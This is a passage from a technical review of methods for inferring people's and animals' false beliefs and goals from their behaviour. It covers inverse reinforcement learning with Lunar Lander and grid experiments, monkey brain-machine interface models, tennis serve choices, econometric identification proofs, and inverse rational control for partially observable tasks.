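Reddy and colleagues first tried the algorithm on simulated users whose beliefs they had set themselves, so they could check the results. On the grid, one user had the keys mixed up in the same way everywhere, while another had them mixed up differently in different places. The recovered beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The consistent mix-up was much easier to recover, and the action-intent prior helped with it, but the prior's effect varied for the other user.

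Another simulated user steered a moving point towards a target with the arrow keys. The keys controlled the point's acceleration, and the point kept drifting after a key press. The user wrongly believed that the keys controlled velocity and that the point had no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or flew off the screen. From these failures, the algorithm correctly recovered both false beliefs, and it did not change the parameters the user was right about.

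Recovered beliefs also helped to infer an unknown goal. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method assumed that the user with the consistent mix-up knew what the keys did, and it could not recover the user's reward function. It succeeded when given the beliefs that inverse soft Q-learning had recovered from other tasks. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

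One reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper thought the comparison with the standard method unfair, because the experiment was set up so that the method's assumption was false. That is true, but the experiment does show how badly the method can perform when its assumption is false. Another reviewer made a more practical objection, doubting that an observer would often want to know the goals of someone who has badly wrong beliefs and is willing to perform other tasks with known goals.

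### The Lunar Lander study

Nobody can directly observe a person's true internal dynamics model, so Reddy and colleagues tested whether the beliefs they recovered from real people were useful. They asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which was a separate task. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people.

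The researchers assumed that players imagined the real game with different settings. Seven numbers, such as engine power and game speed, control its physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations, and the algorithm found the mixture of them that best explained how people played. Inverse soft Q-learning can adjust parameters continuously, but in this study it worked from a list of candidates, as Rafferty and colleagues' method does. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and the speed that best explained people's play was slower than the real one. This fits the players' crashes, which looked as though they were underestimating gravity.

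The assistance program used the recovered model to translate the player's commands. Whenever the player pressed a button, the program calculated where the player expected the spacecraft to go next, then took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. The program didn't need to know where the player was trying to land.

Assistance significantly increased players' rate of successful landings and significantly reduced their crash rate. Players also rated their experience from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average ratings that Reddy and colleagues report.

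| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Players felt that the game did what they intended much more often when a program was changing their commands.

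Reddy and colleagues say these results give them confidence in the recovered beliefs. The results show that the recovered model is useful, but they are weaker evidence that players believed it. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is easier to land even for someone who understands the physics perfectly.

A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper raised a similar question about the grid experiments, asking whether users might know what the keys do but fail to choose the right one in time. The question matters more for Lunar Lander, because the grid users were simulated. The program assisted each Lunar Lander player with a model fitted to earlier players, and when the researchers later fitted a model to that player's own rounds, they got the same one. The twelve players may well have shared a false belief about the game, but the models could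 also match because people have similar reaction times. Unassisted players changed actions 18 times a minute and assisted players 84 times, so players could press the keys fast enough, but they could still have been too slow in deciding which one to press.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might instead know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. The recovered model would then describe how people plan, and they might still answer questions about the physics correctly.

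The goal is also uncertain, because the reward function penalised speed and tilt, and players may have minded these less than the study assumed. Someone who enjoys coming in fast could look like someone who believes the game is slow. A reviewer also raised a version of this problem, asking how one would get a person to pursue a specified reward function in a real application. A study could test the beliefs more directly by pausing the game and asking players to mark where the spacecraft will be in two seconds, which would remove both the time pressure and the reward.

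### A monkey's model of a cursor

An experimenter can have much more control when the subject moves a cursor by brain activity alone. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded tens of neurons at once in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. A brain-machine interface translated the activity into movements of a cursor, which the monkeys had to steer to a target. The cursor followed the equation:

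xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, and u is the recorded neural activity, which serves as the monkey's action. The experimenters chose A, B and b, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. They assumed that the monkey's internal dynamics model had the same form, with its own values of A, B and b.

Visual information took about a tenth of a second to affect the recorded activity, but the monkeys' commands pointed at the target more accurately from the cursor's current position than from where they had last seen it, so they seemed to be predicting its position. The fitting method therefore assumes that the monkey starts from the last cursor position it saw, uses its internal model to estimate where the commands it has sent since then have moved the cursor, and aims straight at the target from that estimated position. The method then finds the internal model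 under which the recorded activity comes closest to doing this. Golub and colleagues had introduced the approach in 2013, and Reddy and colleagues describe that version as limited to linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards.

The monkeys hit nearly every target, in less than a second on average, but the cursor often headed in a slightly wrong direction and sometimes took a long way round. Golub and colleagues found that the mismatch between internal model and interface explained about 65% of these errors (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). In trials not used for fitting, activity that sent the cursor the wrong way would usually have sent it towards the target if the interface had worked as the internal model predicted.

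A flexible model might reduce errors just by fitting noise, so the researchers tested for this in two ways. They simulated noisy commands from a monkey with correct beliefs, and the fitted internal models made the resulting errors larger. They also scrambled the neural activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged, and internal models fitted to the scrambled data no longer explained the errors. An inability to move the cursor in certain directions did not explain the errors either, since the monkeys' neural activity covered the whole range.

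Golub and colleagues also fitted internal models to the cursor's movements without the neural data, and these models could not explain the errors. Many patterns of neural activity produce the same movement through the interface but would produce different movements through the monkey's internal model. An observer who sees only the cursor's movement therefore lacks the information that shows what the monkey was trying to do.

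Golub and colleagues tried several accounts of how the monkey keeps track of the cursor, including one in which it aims from the last position it saw. All of them explained the data about equally well, and all included a similar mapping from neural activity to intended movement. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the monkeys were wrong about this mapping than for any particular account of how they predicted the cursor's position.

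### What tennis players believe about their serves

The tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024; in print 2025). The known goal is to win the service game, the run of points in which one player serves. For each serve, the server chooses whether to aim to the receiver's left, to their right or at their body.

The data come from the Match Charting Project, a public database in which volunteers record matches point by point. Anderson and colleagues downloaded 3,587 matches with 548,302 serves. They concentrated on hard-court matches from ten pairings of six players who had all been ranked first in the world, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

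A server cares about the chance that a serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. In principle, the server's beliefs about both could depend on the serve's direction, the score and the directions of the last two first serves, which would mean estimating 1,788 probabilities. Because a typical pairing had only 100 to 200 service games, Anderson and colleagues assumed that the beliefs depend only on the serve's direction, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the last first serve to that side. This leaves 32 numbers to estimate, plus one for the noise in the server's choices.

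Serve directions alone could not determine even these 32. A server who just wants to win the current serve cares only about the chance that it lands in multiplied by the chance of then winning the rally. A serve that lands in 60% of the time and then wins 70% of rallies is therefore worth the same to that server as one that lands in 70% of the time and wins 60%. Anderson and colleagues get around this by fitting one set of probabilities to both the serve choices and the outcomes. The estimated beliefs are a compromise between the two, and probably make the players look better informed than they are. To measure how wrong the beliefs are, the researchers compare them with probabilities estimated without assuming that the serve choices are sensible.

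They used the latter probabilities to calculate the best serve in every situation, assuming the receiver doesn't adapt. All ten servers could have won more often. Nadal would have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92%, and Federer would have raised his from 82% to 88%. Djokovic, for instance, should generally have hit his first serves to Nadal's backhand and his second serves wide. The gains are large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games instead of 50%. The gains would shrink once the receiver noticed the change, so they are a better measure of missed opportunities than of future results.

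Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main cause is false beliefs, and that the players choose well given what they believe. But they estimate beliefs by picking ones that make the observed serves look sensible, so we should expect the serves to suit the estimated beliefs. The better evidence is that those beliefs don't match the outcomes, though the size of the mismatch depends on how far ahead the players are assumed to plan.

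The researchers tested three versions, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. If Nadal plans for the whole game, his estimated beliefs imply that he will win only 64% of his service games against Federer. He actually won 79% in the data used for this comparison. If he plans only for the current point, his estimated beliefs imply 81%, so he no longer looks like a pessimist. Planning for the point fitted best in four of the ten pairings, planning for the serve in three and planning for the game in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves that made no assumption about beliefs fitted better than all three.

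A reviewer suggested that players may know things the data don't show, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues reply that their recommended serves need no such knowledge and would still win more often on average. This doesn't seem to account for servers who use such knowledge to choose a target. If a server aims at the body only after noticing that the receiver is leaning the wrong way, those serves will do unusually well, and someone who always aims at the body will win less often than their success rate suggests. The researchers agree that the ultimate test would be to have players try the new strategies.

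### Other uses of known rewards

An observer who knows a well-informed agent's goal can also learn about the world from its behaviour, as when a local driver brakes early for ice. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023) infers the true dynamics from a known reward function and the behaviour of a nearly optimal expert, even where there are few recorded transitions. The method produces a probability distribution over possible dynamics, which shows how uncertain the answer is, whereas inverse soft Q-learning gives a single best fit.

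A more recent proposal, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), avoids modelling beliefs at all. It describes earlier research that used tasks with known rewards to estimate how noisy people's choices are or what they believe about the dynamics, and proposes using such tasks to train a system that infers rewards directly from behaviour. Researchers then don't have to decide in advance whether people's mistakes come from false beliefs, poor planning or something else, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the Lunar Lander and tennis studies. But the system outputs a reward function, so it would be of little use to a teacher who knows that the student wants to win the game and needs to find out what the student has misunderstood.

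## Recovering beliefs and goals together

Often an observer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it believes. An and colleagues proved that the observer can still infer both from the agent's choices if the agent is approaching a deadline. As the deadline gets closer, the future matters less, so the agent's choices change even though its beliefs and rewards stay the same. How its choices change depends on what it believes.

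### A taxi driver nearing retirement

Suppose a taxi driver will retire in four years. Each year the car is either sound or worn, and the driver either services it or skips the service. A sound car earns 2 more per year than a worn one, and a service costs 1. The driver believes that a sound car has a 90% chance of still being sound next year with a service and a 50% chance without one. A worn car has a 60% chance of becoming sound with a service and no chance without one. If the driver doesn't discount the future, the softmax rule gives these service rates:

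| Years left, including this one | Sound car | Worn car |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.6% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |

In the final year a service has no later benefit, so the driver rarely bothers. Someone who serviced cars for fun, without expecting it to do any good, would keep doing it at the same rate until the end.

An observer who sees only these rates can work out the driver's beliefs. Let Lₜ be the log-odds of servicing a sound car in year t. By the softmax rule,

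Lₜ = c + γ d Dₜ₊₁

Here c is the immediate reward for servicing minus that for skipping. The belief d is how much the driver thinks a service raises a sound car's chance of staying sound. Dₜ₊₁ is how much more the driver will value a sound car than a worn one at the start of next year. Since c and d stay the same, subtracting last year's equation from this year's removes c:

ΔLₜ = γ d ΔDₜ₊₁

The symbol Δ means the change since the previous year. The reward for servicing no longer appears, but the remaining term is the product of a belief and a value, which presents the same difficulty as the riverbank example.

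The softmax rule provides a second equation. It implies that the value of being in a state equals the value of skipping the service there, minus the logarithm of the probability of skipping. (The more likely the driver is to service the car, the more the option of a service must be worth.) Taking changes from year to year again gives:

ΔDₜ = γ e ΔDₜ₊₁ − ΔMₜ

Mₜ is the logarithm of the probability of skipping with a sound car, minus the same logarithm for a worn car. The belief e is how much likelier the driver thinks a sound car is than a worn one to be sound next year if neither gets a service. Using the first equation to replace the unknown values D in the second leaves:

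ΔMₜ = A ΔLₜ − B ΔLₜ₋₁, where A = e/d and B = 1/(γd)

The observer can calculate everything here from the service rates except A and B. The last two years give two linear equations:

−0.135 = −0.320 A + 0.106 B

−0.200 = −0.800 A + 0.320 B

The solution is A = 1.25 and B = 2.5, so d = 0.4 and e = 0.5. Both d and e are differences between beliefs, so the observer also needs one actual belief. It seems safe to assume the driver knows that a worn car won't become sound without a service. The driver must then believe that a sound car has a 50% chance of staying sound without a service and a 90% chance with one. In the final year, the log-odds of servicing a worn car fall by 1.2, which is 1.5 times the fall for a sound car. The driver must therefore believe that a service raises a worn car's chance of becoming sound by 1.5 × 0.4, from 0 to 60%.

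However, the observer needs extremely accurate service rates. The log-odds for a sound car fall by 0.106, then 0.320, then 0.800, so the second fall is about 3 times the first and the third is 2.5 times the second. If these two ratios were equal, one equation would be a multiple of the other and the observer couldn't solve them. Because the ratios are close, tiny errors in the rates can change the solution greatly. If the observer records the first rate in the table as 55% instead of 55.6%, the equations give the driver's believed chance that a serviced sound car stays sound as 148%. A recorded rate of 56% gives a believed chance of 56%, and a recorded rate of 57% gives −37%.

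An and colleagues warn that formulas like these can be unstable. They instead recommend maximum likelihood, which means searching for the beliefs and rewards that make all the recorded choices most probable. This rules out impossible probabilities, but it can't supply information that the choices lack.

One test of estimating beliefs and rewards together used simulated agents with three states, two actions and six periods. With 2,500 agents, the average estimates of the three rewards were −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13, close to the true values of −2, 0.4 and 2.1. Beliefs were harder to recover. One probability with a true value of 0.2 was estimated at 0.38 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29 across repeated simulations. Assuming rational expectations instead made the reward estimates wrong by 27%, 40% and 22%, and these errors persisted as the sample grew.

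### What the proof assumes

With more states, d and e become matrices, but the steps are the same. The observer compares periods to remove the rewards, substitutes to remove the future values, and solves linear equations for the beliefs. With J states, this requires choice probabilities from 2J consecutive periods, which means four for the taxi and six for a problem with three states. If the observer already knows everything the agent believes about one action, J + 1 periods are enough. With that knowledge and 2J periods, the observer can also work out the discount factor, which the basic proof takes as given.

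| Assumption | What it means for the taxi driver |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and rewards stay fixed | The driver learns nothing new about cars and doesn't get tired of servicing them |
| Hidden shocks to the agent's tastes have a known distribution, are independent over time and don't affect the next state | The softmax rule holds, and a passing whim to skip a service has no other effect on the car |
| The observer knows the discount factor | The observer knows how much next year matters to the driver |
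| The agent believes that two of the actions have sufficiently different effects (a rank condition) | The driver thinks a service makes some difference to a sound car |
| Choice probabilities change in sufficiently varied ways (another rank condition) | The falls in the log-odds don't all have the same ratio |
| The observer knows the agent's beliefs about one action in one state | The driver knows that a worn car won't mend itself |
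| One action has a reward of 0 in every state (needed only to recover rewards) | Skipping a service is worth the same with a sound car as with a worn one |

An observer can check the rank condition on choice probabilities against the data, but most of the other assumptions need support from elsewhere. For the assumption of one known belief, An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's estimates of their chances of survival matched actuarial tables at age 68. This gives the assumption some support, but people who are too pessimistic when young and too optimistic when old will be right at some age in between. An observer can use that age only if someone has already identified it.

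The assumption about the reference action is false for the taxi driver, who earns more with a sound car even in a year without a service. An observer who made this assumption would still get the beliefs right from the equations above, because the rewards for skipping and servicing both cancel out. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes a similar point about quantities calculated from rewards. Some of these quantities are the same under every reward function that fits the choices, so an observer can estimate them without fixing the reward of any action.

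The proof also extends to a population with several types of people who have different beliefs or goals, provided the observer knows how many types there are and nobody changes type. An and colleagues show that the observer can then infer each type's choice probabilities from repeated choices by the same people, and apply the main method to each type separately. This generally takes more periods of data.

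### When there is no deadline

A driver who never retires faces the same decision every year, so the service rates don't change over time. In that case, An and colleagues need another variable that affects the rewards and whose movements the agent understands. This could be the price of a service, but the driver would have to know how garage prices tend to change from year to year, and the price would have to move independently of the car's condition.

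The reward for servicing must also be linear in the price, so that a rise from £100 to £110 reduces it by the same amount as a rise from £110 to £120. The observer measures how much each rise changes the log-odds of servicing and subtracts one change from the other. This cancels the effect of the immediate reward, so any remaining difference must come from the driver's expectations about the future, which depend on beliefs about the car. If the car can be in J conditions, the observer needs at least J + 2 prices. The observer must also know everything the driver believes about skipping a service and set the reward for skipping to 0.

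If the driver minds the second price rise more than the first, this method will wrongly attribute the difference to a belief about the car. Even when every assumption held, the estimates in An and colleagues' simulations varied widely. With 2,500 agents, estimates of a belief with a true value of 0.7 averaged 0.72 but had a standard deviation of 0.31, so a single study could easily have produced an estimate of 0.4 or close to 1.

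### Women's work and expected income

An and colleagues applied the version of the method for decisions with a deadline to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They used 23,225 yearly observations of 1,767 women aged between 39 and 60, and treated 60 as the last age at which a woman decides whether to work. Household income could be low (up to $17,000 a year), medium or high (over $150,000). Each year the household decides whether the wife will work, knowing that this may affect next year's income. The method needs one belief in advance, so An and colleagues assumed that high-income households with a working wife have accurate expectations.

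The table compares some of the estimated beliefs with what actually happened to households in the survey.

| Income this year | Wife this year | Income next year | Believed chance | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | At home | High | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Low | Working | High | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium | At home | Low | 24.3% | 6.9% |
| Medium | Working | Low | 33.0% | 3.9% |
| High | At home | Low | 45.0% | 0.7% |

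An and colleagues conclude that low-income households are too optimistic about their future income and high-income households too pessimistic. In the version of the paper they published in 2021, they also conclude that workers don't have rational expectations about income.

The individual estimates are hard to believe. They imply that a household living on less than $17,000 thinks it has a 25% chance of making more than $150,000 next year, and that it thinks this is more likely if the wife stays at home. A medium-income household apparently thinks that a wife's job makes it more likely to become poor. High-income households are assumed to have accurate expectations while the wife works, but the estimates imply that they think they have a 45% chance of falling below $17,000 within a year if she stops. Such large income changes hardly ever happen, and people in their forties and fifties have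 had a long time to learn this.

A more likely explanation is that some of the method's assumptions are wrong. It assumes that the reward from working is the same at 40 as at 60, apart from the effect of income. If a woman's health gets worse, or her parents begin to need care, she may work less for reasons unrelated to her expectations. The method cannot represent this, so it can only fit the change by adjusting its estimates of the household's beliefs and fixed rewards.

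The changes that should reveal beliefs are also very small. In An and colleagues' fitted model, the share of low-income women who work is 45.9% at age 55 and 46.0% at 58, then rises to 46.3% at 59 and 47.6% at 60. The survey has only about 1,050 observations at each age. Even if all of them came from low-income households, the standard error of an employment rate would be about 1.5 percentage points, several times larger than any change before age 60.

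An and colleagues also calculated what women would do if they kept the same preferences but had accurate expectations. At 55, the share working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% among women with low household incomes and from 63.0% to 64.6% among those with medium incomes. Among those with high incomes it would fall from 65.0% to 61.2%. They suggest that telling low-income women how household incomes really change might encourage more of them to work.

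These effects are surprisingly small for such large errors. Correcting all of a low-income household's beliefs, including its belief that it has a one-in-four chance of sudden wealth, changes the employment rate by less than two percentage points. An error elsewhere in the model that shifts the predicted employment rate by two points could therefore be enough to produce beliefs as strange as these.

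An and colleagues set the reward for staying at home to 0 at every level of income, which may be such a mistake. The proof doesn't need this assumption to recover beliefs, but their estimates depend on it, because they calculate each year's choices by working backwards from rewards at age 60. Under this assumption, a household in which the wife stays at home gets the same reward from an income of $150,000 as from one of $17,000. Income can matter only by changing how much the household likes her to work. By the softmax formula, a 60-year-old's household then prefers a medium income, which it values at 1.02, to a high one, which it values at 0.94.

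### Joint estimation in machine learning

Herman and colleagues estimate rewards and dynamics together without relying on a deadline. Their algorithm starts by guessing the dynamics from recorded transitions, then solves the soft Bellman equation to get a policy. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the recorded behaviour, adjusts all the parameters to make that behaviour more probable, and repeats the process until the parameters converge. In principle, the agent's internal dynamics model and the true dynamics can have separate parameters.

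The researchers tested the algorithm on an agent finding its way across a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, the agent moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. In forest, it moved in its chosen direction only 30% of the time, so it had to decide whether a shortcut through the trees was worth the risk. The algorithm estimated the dynamics more accurately than two standard methods and needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the agent's behaviour well. It also did better than those methods when the researchers transferred its estimates to a different satellite image.

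Two restrictions made the problem manageable. The reward depended only on a square's brightness and whether it was the goal, so it had only two unknown weights. All patches of forest shared the same dynamics, as did all patches of open ground, so the algorithm had to estimate only 45 parameters for the dynamics, however large the map. Behaviour in one part of the forest therefore provided information about the rest of it.

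But the most important assumption was that the agent knew the true dynamics. This let the algorithm use every recorded slip as evidence about what the agent believed, and every detour as evidence about how slippery the forest was. Economists have a similar approach, which Rawat and Rust call the full likelihood, that uses the same transition probabilities to explain both people's choices and what happened next. The satellite test therefore shows that the algorithm can learn about the world from a well-informed agent. Herman and colleagues left comparing an agent's beliefs with the truth to future work.

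Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the agent's beliefs are probably fairly accurate. Their method chooses a reward function and an internal dynamics model T to maximise the average, over all recorded steps, of:

log π(a | s) + κ log T(s′ | s, a)

The first term rewards explanations that make the agent's actions probable, and the second rewards explanations in which the agent would have expected what happened next. The weight κ represents how accurate the observer thinks the agent's beliefs are. At κ = 0 the observer makes no assumption about accuracy, while a very large κ comes close to assuming rational expectations.

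Wei and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one and could not move diagonally. With κ at 0.001, the method inferred that the expert believed diagonal moves were possible, especially ones towards the goal. It also spread the estimated reward widely, placing only 21% on the goal square, when all of it should have been there. Raising κ to 0.5 increased this share to 43% and made the impossible moves rarer. Wei and colleagues explain that, without the accuracy term, the method can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They say the term alleviates this problem "to some extent".

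The expert on the grid had accurate beliefs, so assuming accurate beliefs was bound to help. An agent with false beliefs would be a harder test. On the riverbank, every pair of believed chance p and prize R with pR = 1 fits the agent's choices equally well, so only the second term distinguishes them, and it is largest when p equals the observed rate of success. If half of the attempts succeed, the method will infer that the agent believes its chance is 50%, even if the agent is certain of success. The result is the same for any κ above 0.

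The same thing happens in larger problems if the rewards are unrestricted. The method can detect a false belief only if the observer restricts the rewards enough that accurate beliefs fit the behaviour badly. Wei and colleagues, for instance, allowed rewards on the grid to depend only on the square.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train robots from a few demonstrations, so it made sense to favour accurate beliefs. They prove a limit on how much worse than the expert a trained robot can do. When the robot has to plan far ahead, errors in the dynamics affect this limit far more than errors in the policy. In tests with simulated walking, hopping and running robots, their two algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six of nine settings. With a large κ, the method assumes the worst about unrecorded situations, which discourages the robot from trying anything too unfamiliar. But this caution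 is a poor guide to what the expert believes about unfamiliar situations, and they leave the search for assumptions that suit people with biased beliefs to future research.

### What firms expect their rivals to do

A firm deciding whether to open a restaurant has to predict the behaviour of its competitors, which are part of its environment. Most research on how industries change over time assumes that firms predict each other correctly. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes the usual version of this assumption, in which every firm does the best it can given the others' actual strategies. This is the equivalent of rational expectations for a game.

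Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, dropped this assumption to study where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants. They looked for something that changes what a firm expects its rival to do but has no direct effect on the firm's own profits, and chose the locations of the rival's restaurants in the previous year. Burger King's existing restaurants affect where it will operate next, because restaurants cost less to run when they are close together and it has already paid to open the ones it has. The paper assumes that these restaurants affect McDonald's profits only through what Burger King does this year.

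A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose a new restaurant is worth 2 to McDonald's if Burger King stays away and −1 if Burger King comes too. If McDonald's believes Burger King will come with probability b, opening is worth 2 − 3b. The observer doesn't know these values, but sees three groups of towns that are alike except for their distance from Burger King's existing restaurants.

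| Towns | Burger King opens | McDonald's opens | Log-odds for McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very near | 80% | 40% | −0.4 |
| Near | 60% | 55% | 0.2 |
| Far | 20% | 62% | 0.5 |

If McDonald's predicted Burger King correctly everywhere, the log-odds in the last column, plotted against Burger King's actual rate, would fall on a straight line. They don't, so the observer can tell that some of McDonald's beliefs are wrong, but not yet which ones. Aguirregabiria and Magesan use this kind of comparison to test whether firms' beliefs are correct.

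To recover the beliefs themselves, they assume that firms correctly predict how often their rival will open in towns near the rival's existing restaurants. Two such groups of towns are enough. In the example, a fall of 20 percentage points in Burger King's opening rate raises McDonald's log-odds of opening by 0.6, so competition must reduce McDonald's payoff from opening by 3, and opening without competition must be worth 2. In the distant towns, log-odds of 0.5 then imply that McDonald's expects Burger King to open half of the time, when it actually opens only 20% of the time.

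Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence of biased beliefs in the real data, and found that assuming correct beliefs made competition look considerably less harmful to profits than it was. This also happens in the example because McDonald's doesn't take advantage of the distant towns where it would have little competition, so a straight line fitted to all three groups puts the cost of competition at about 1.4 instead of 3.

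Firms plausibly make better predictions where their rival already operates. But the distant towns may also differ in ways the observer can't see. If restaurant rents were higher there, McDonald's might avoid them even though it knew Burger King was unlikely to come. An observer with records of rents and sales could check this. Aguirregabiria has also studied how much an observer can learn about firms' beliefs from their choices alone, and how much with added data on consumer demand or firms' costs.

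## Agents that see only part of the situation

The taxi driver in the earlier example could see whether the car was sound or worn. Suppose the wear is hidden, and the driver has to judge it by whether the car rattles. The driver now has a belief about the car's condition that changes from month to month, as well as a fixed internal dynamics model of how fast cars wear out. If the driver pays for a service the car doesn't need, the mistake could come from either the belief or the model.

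The table shows three such drivers, with invented numbers. Each hears a rattle in the first month, doesn't get the car serviced, and then hears nothing for three months.

| Driver | Believed chance that a sound car wears out in a month | Initial belief that the car is worn | Believed chance of a rattle (worn car / sound car) | Belief after the rattle | Belief after three quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
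| Expects fast wear | 30% | 20% | 60% / 20% | 70% | 57% |
| Suspicious from the start | 10% | 38% | 60% / 20% | 70% | 34% |
| Trusts rattles | 10% | 20% | 60% / 10% | 70% | 27% |

After the rattle, all three drivers are 70% sure that the car is worn, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices that month. Their beliefs diverge over the quiet months, because a driver who expects fast wear is less reassured by silence. The observer therefore needs to see a series of choices and know what the driver heard.

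### How a belief changes

The standard description of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds two things to an ordinary decision process: a set of observations o, such as a rattle or silence, and the probability O(o | s′, a) of each observation in each state. The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief b(s), the probability it gives to each state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

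b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

The sum is the agent's prediction, which it makes using its internal dynamics model T. The agent then multiplies the prediction by the probability of what it observed, and Z makes the results add up to one. For the driver who expects fast wear, the predicted chance that the car is worn is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the rattle raises it to 0.70. Like T, O is the agent's own version and may be false, as it may be for the driver who trusts rattles.

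Beliefs now replace states, so the policy becomes π(a | b), and the agent assigns a value Q(b, a) to each action under each belief. The agent uses T to update its beliefs and to plan, so a false T distorts both what it thinks has already happened and what it expects next.

Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, simplify the problem by assuming that all agents start with the same probabilities and never forget anything. Their beliefs can then differ only because they have observed different things. In one example, a government that may have tested its enemy's anthrax vaccine decides whether to buy anthrax, and an analyst uses that decision to judge whether the vaccine works. The assumption lets the analyst learn about the world from an agent's behaviour, but it excludes agents whose internal dynamics model is false.

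### Inverse rational control

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that such an agent knows how its task is structured but may be wrong about the values of its parameters, and that it does the best it can given its beliefs. Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* gives the example of a hunting animal that hears several noises. If one animal is making them all, the hunter should pick a noise and go after it. A hunter that wrongly thinks the noises come from many animals may keep scanning its surroundings instead, which is sensible given its belief but wastes time.

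The observer first describes a family of tasks with parameters θ, which include the rates at which things change, the reliability of the agent's observations, and the costs of its actions. Solving the POMDP for a given θ shows how an agent with those costs and those assumptions about the environment would act under any belief about the current state. The observer then looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

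The agent's beliefs are hidden from the observer, so Wu and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first uses the current guess at θ to work out how probable each sequence of beliefs is, given what the agent saw and did. It then adjusts θ to increase the average, over those sequences, of:

Σₜ [log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) + log P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁; θ)]

As when the agent sees everything, estimating θ does not require the true dynamics. Each round improves the fit, but the procedure can stop at a θ that fits better than nearby values without being the best overall.

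### The two-box test

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. The animal can't see food appear or disappear, and a coloured light on each box is an unreliable sign of whether there is any inside. The animal gains 1 for food and 0.2 for each time step it rests between the boxes. It loses 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box and 0.4 for walking from one box to the other.

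In the first box, food appeared with a 15% chance per time step and disappeared with a 5% chance, but the researchers made the animal believe these chances were 20% and 10%. Without the light, an animal with these beliefs would think a box it had emptied was more likely than not to contain food again after four time steps, instead of the correct five. In the long run, it would expect to find food there 67% of the time instead of 75%.

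From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the method recovered parameters close to the animal's own, and its estimates of the animal's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. It overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear and how much it disliked pressing the button, and underestimated how often it expected food to disappear. As in the riverbank problem, these errors offset each other, because an animal that expects more food but dislikes pressing more will press about as often.

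Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to limited data. They also simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters, and it divided its time and spaced its button presses much as the first had. They present this as a success, which it is for predicting behaviour, but it also shows that two animals with somewhat different beliefs can be hard to tell apart by their behaviour.

An observer can check whether an animal is tracking something hidden. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a task with two feeding sites, only one of which can provide food at any time. The active site sometimes fails to deliver, and any attempt may switch which site is active. One reward proves that the current site was active, so an animal that understands the task learns no more from ten rewards than from one. It should decide when to leave by counting failures since the last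 reward, while an animal that adds up good and bad experiences will stay longer after ten rewards than after one.

### Steering to a vanished target

Solving the task again for every guess at θ becomes impractical when the agent can move in any direction at any speed. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) instead trains one agent to handle every θ. The agent's neural networks take θ and the current belief as inputs, and each training episode uses a new random θ. The observer can then work out how someone would act if they thought the joystick was half as sensitive as it really is, without training a new agent.

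The observer also no longer has to see everything the agent sees. Some of the noise in perception arises inside the nervous system, where an experimenter can't record it. Kwon and colleagues therefore sample 50 sequences of observations the agent might have had. They compute the beliefs that would follow from each with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a best estimate and its margin of error. Then they look for the θ that makes both the sampled observations and the agent's actual actions probable.

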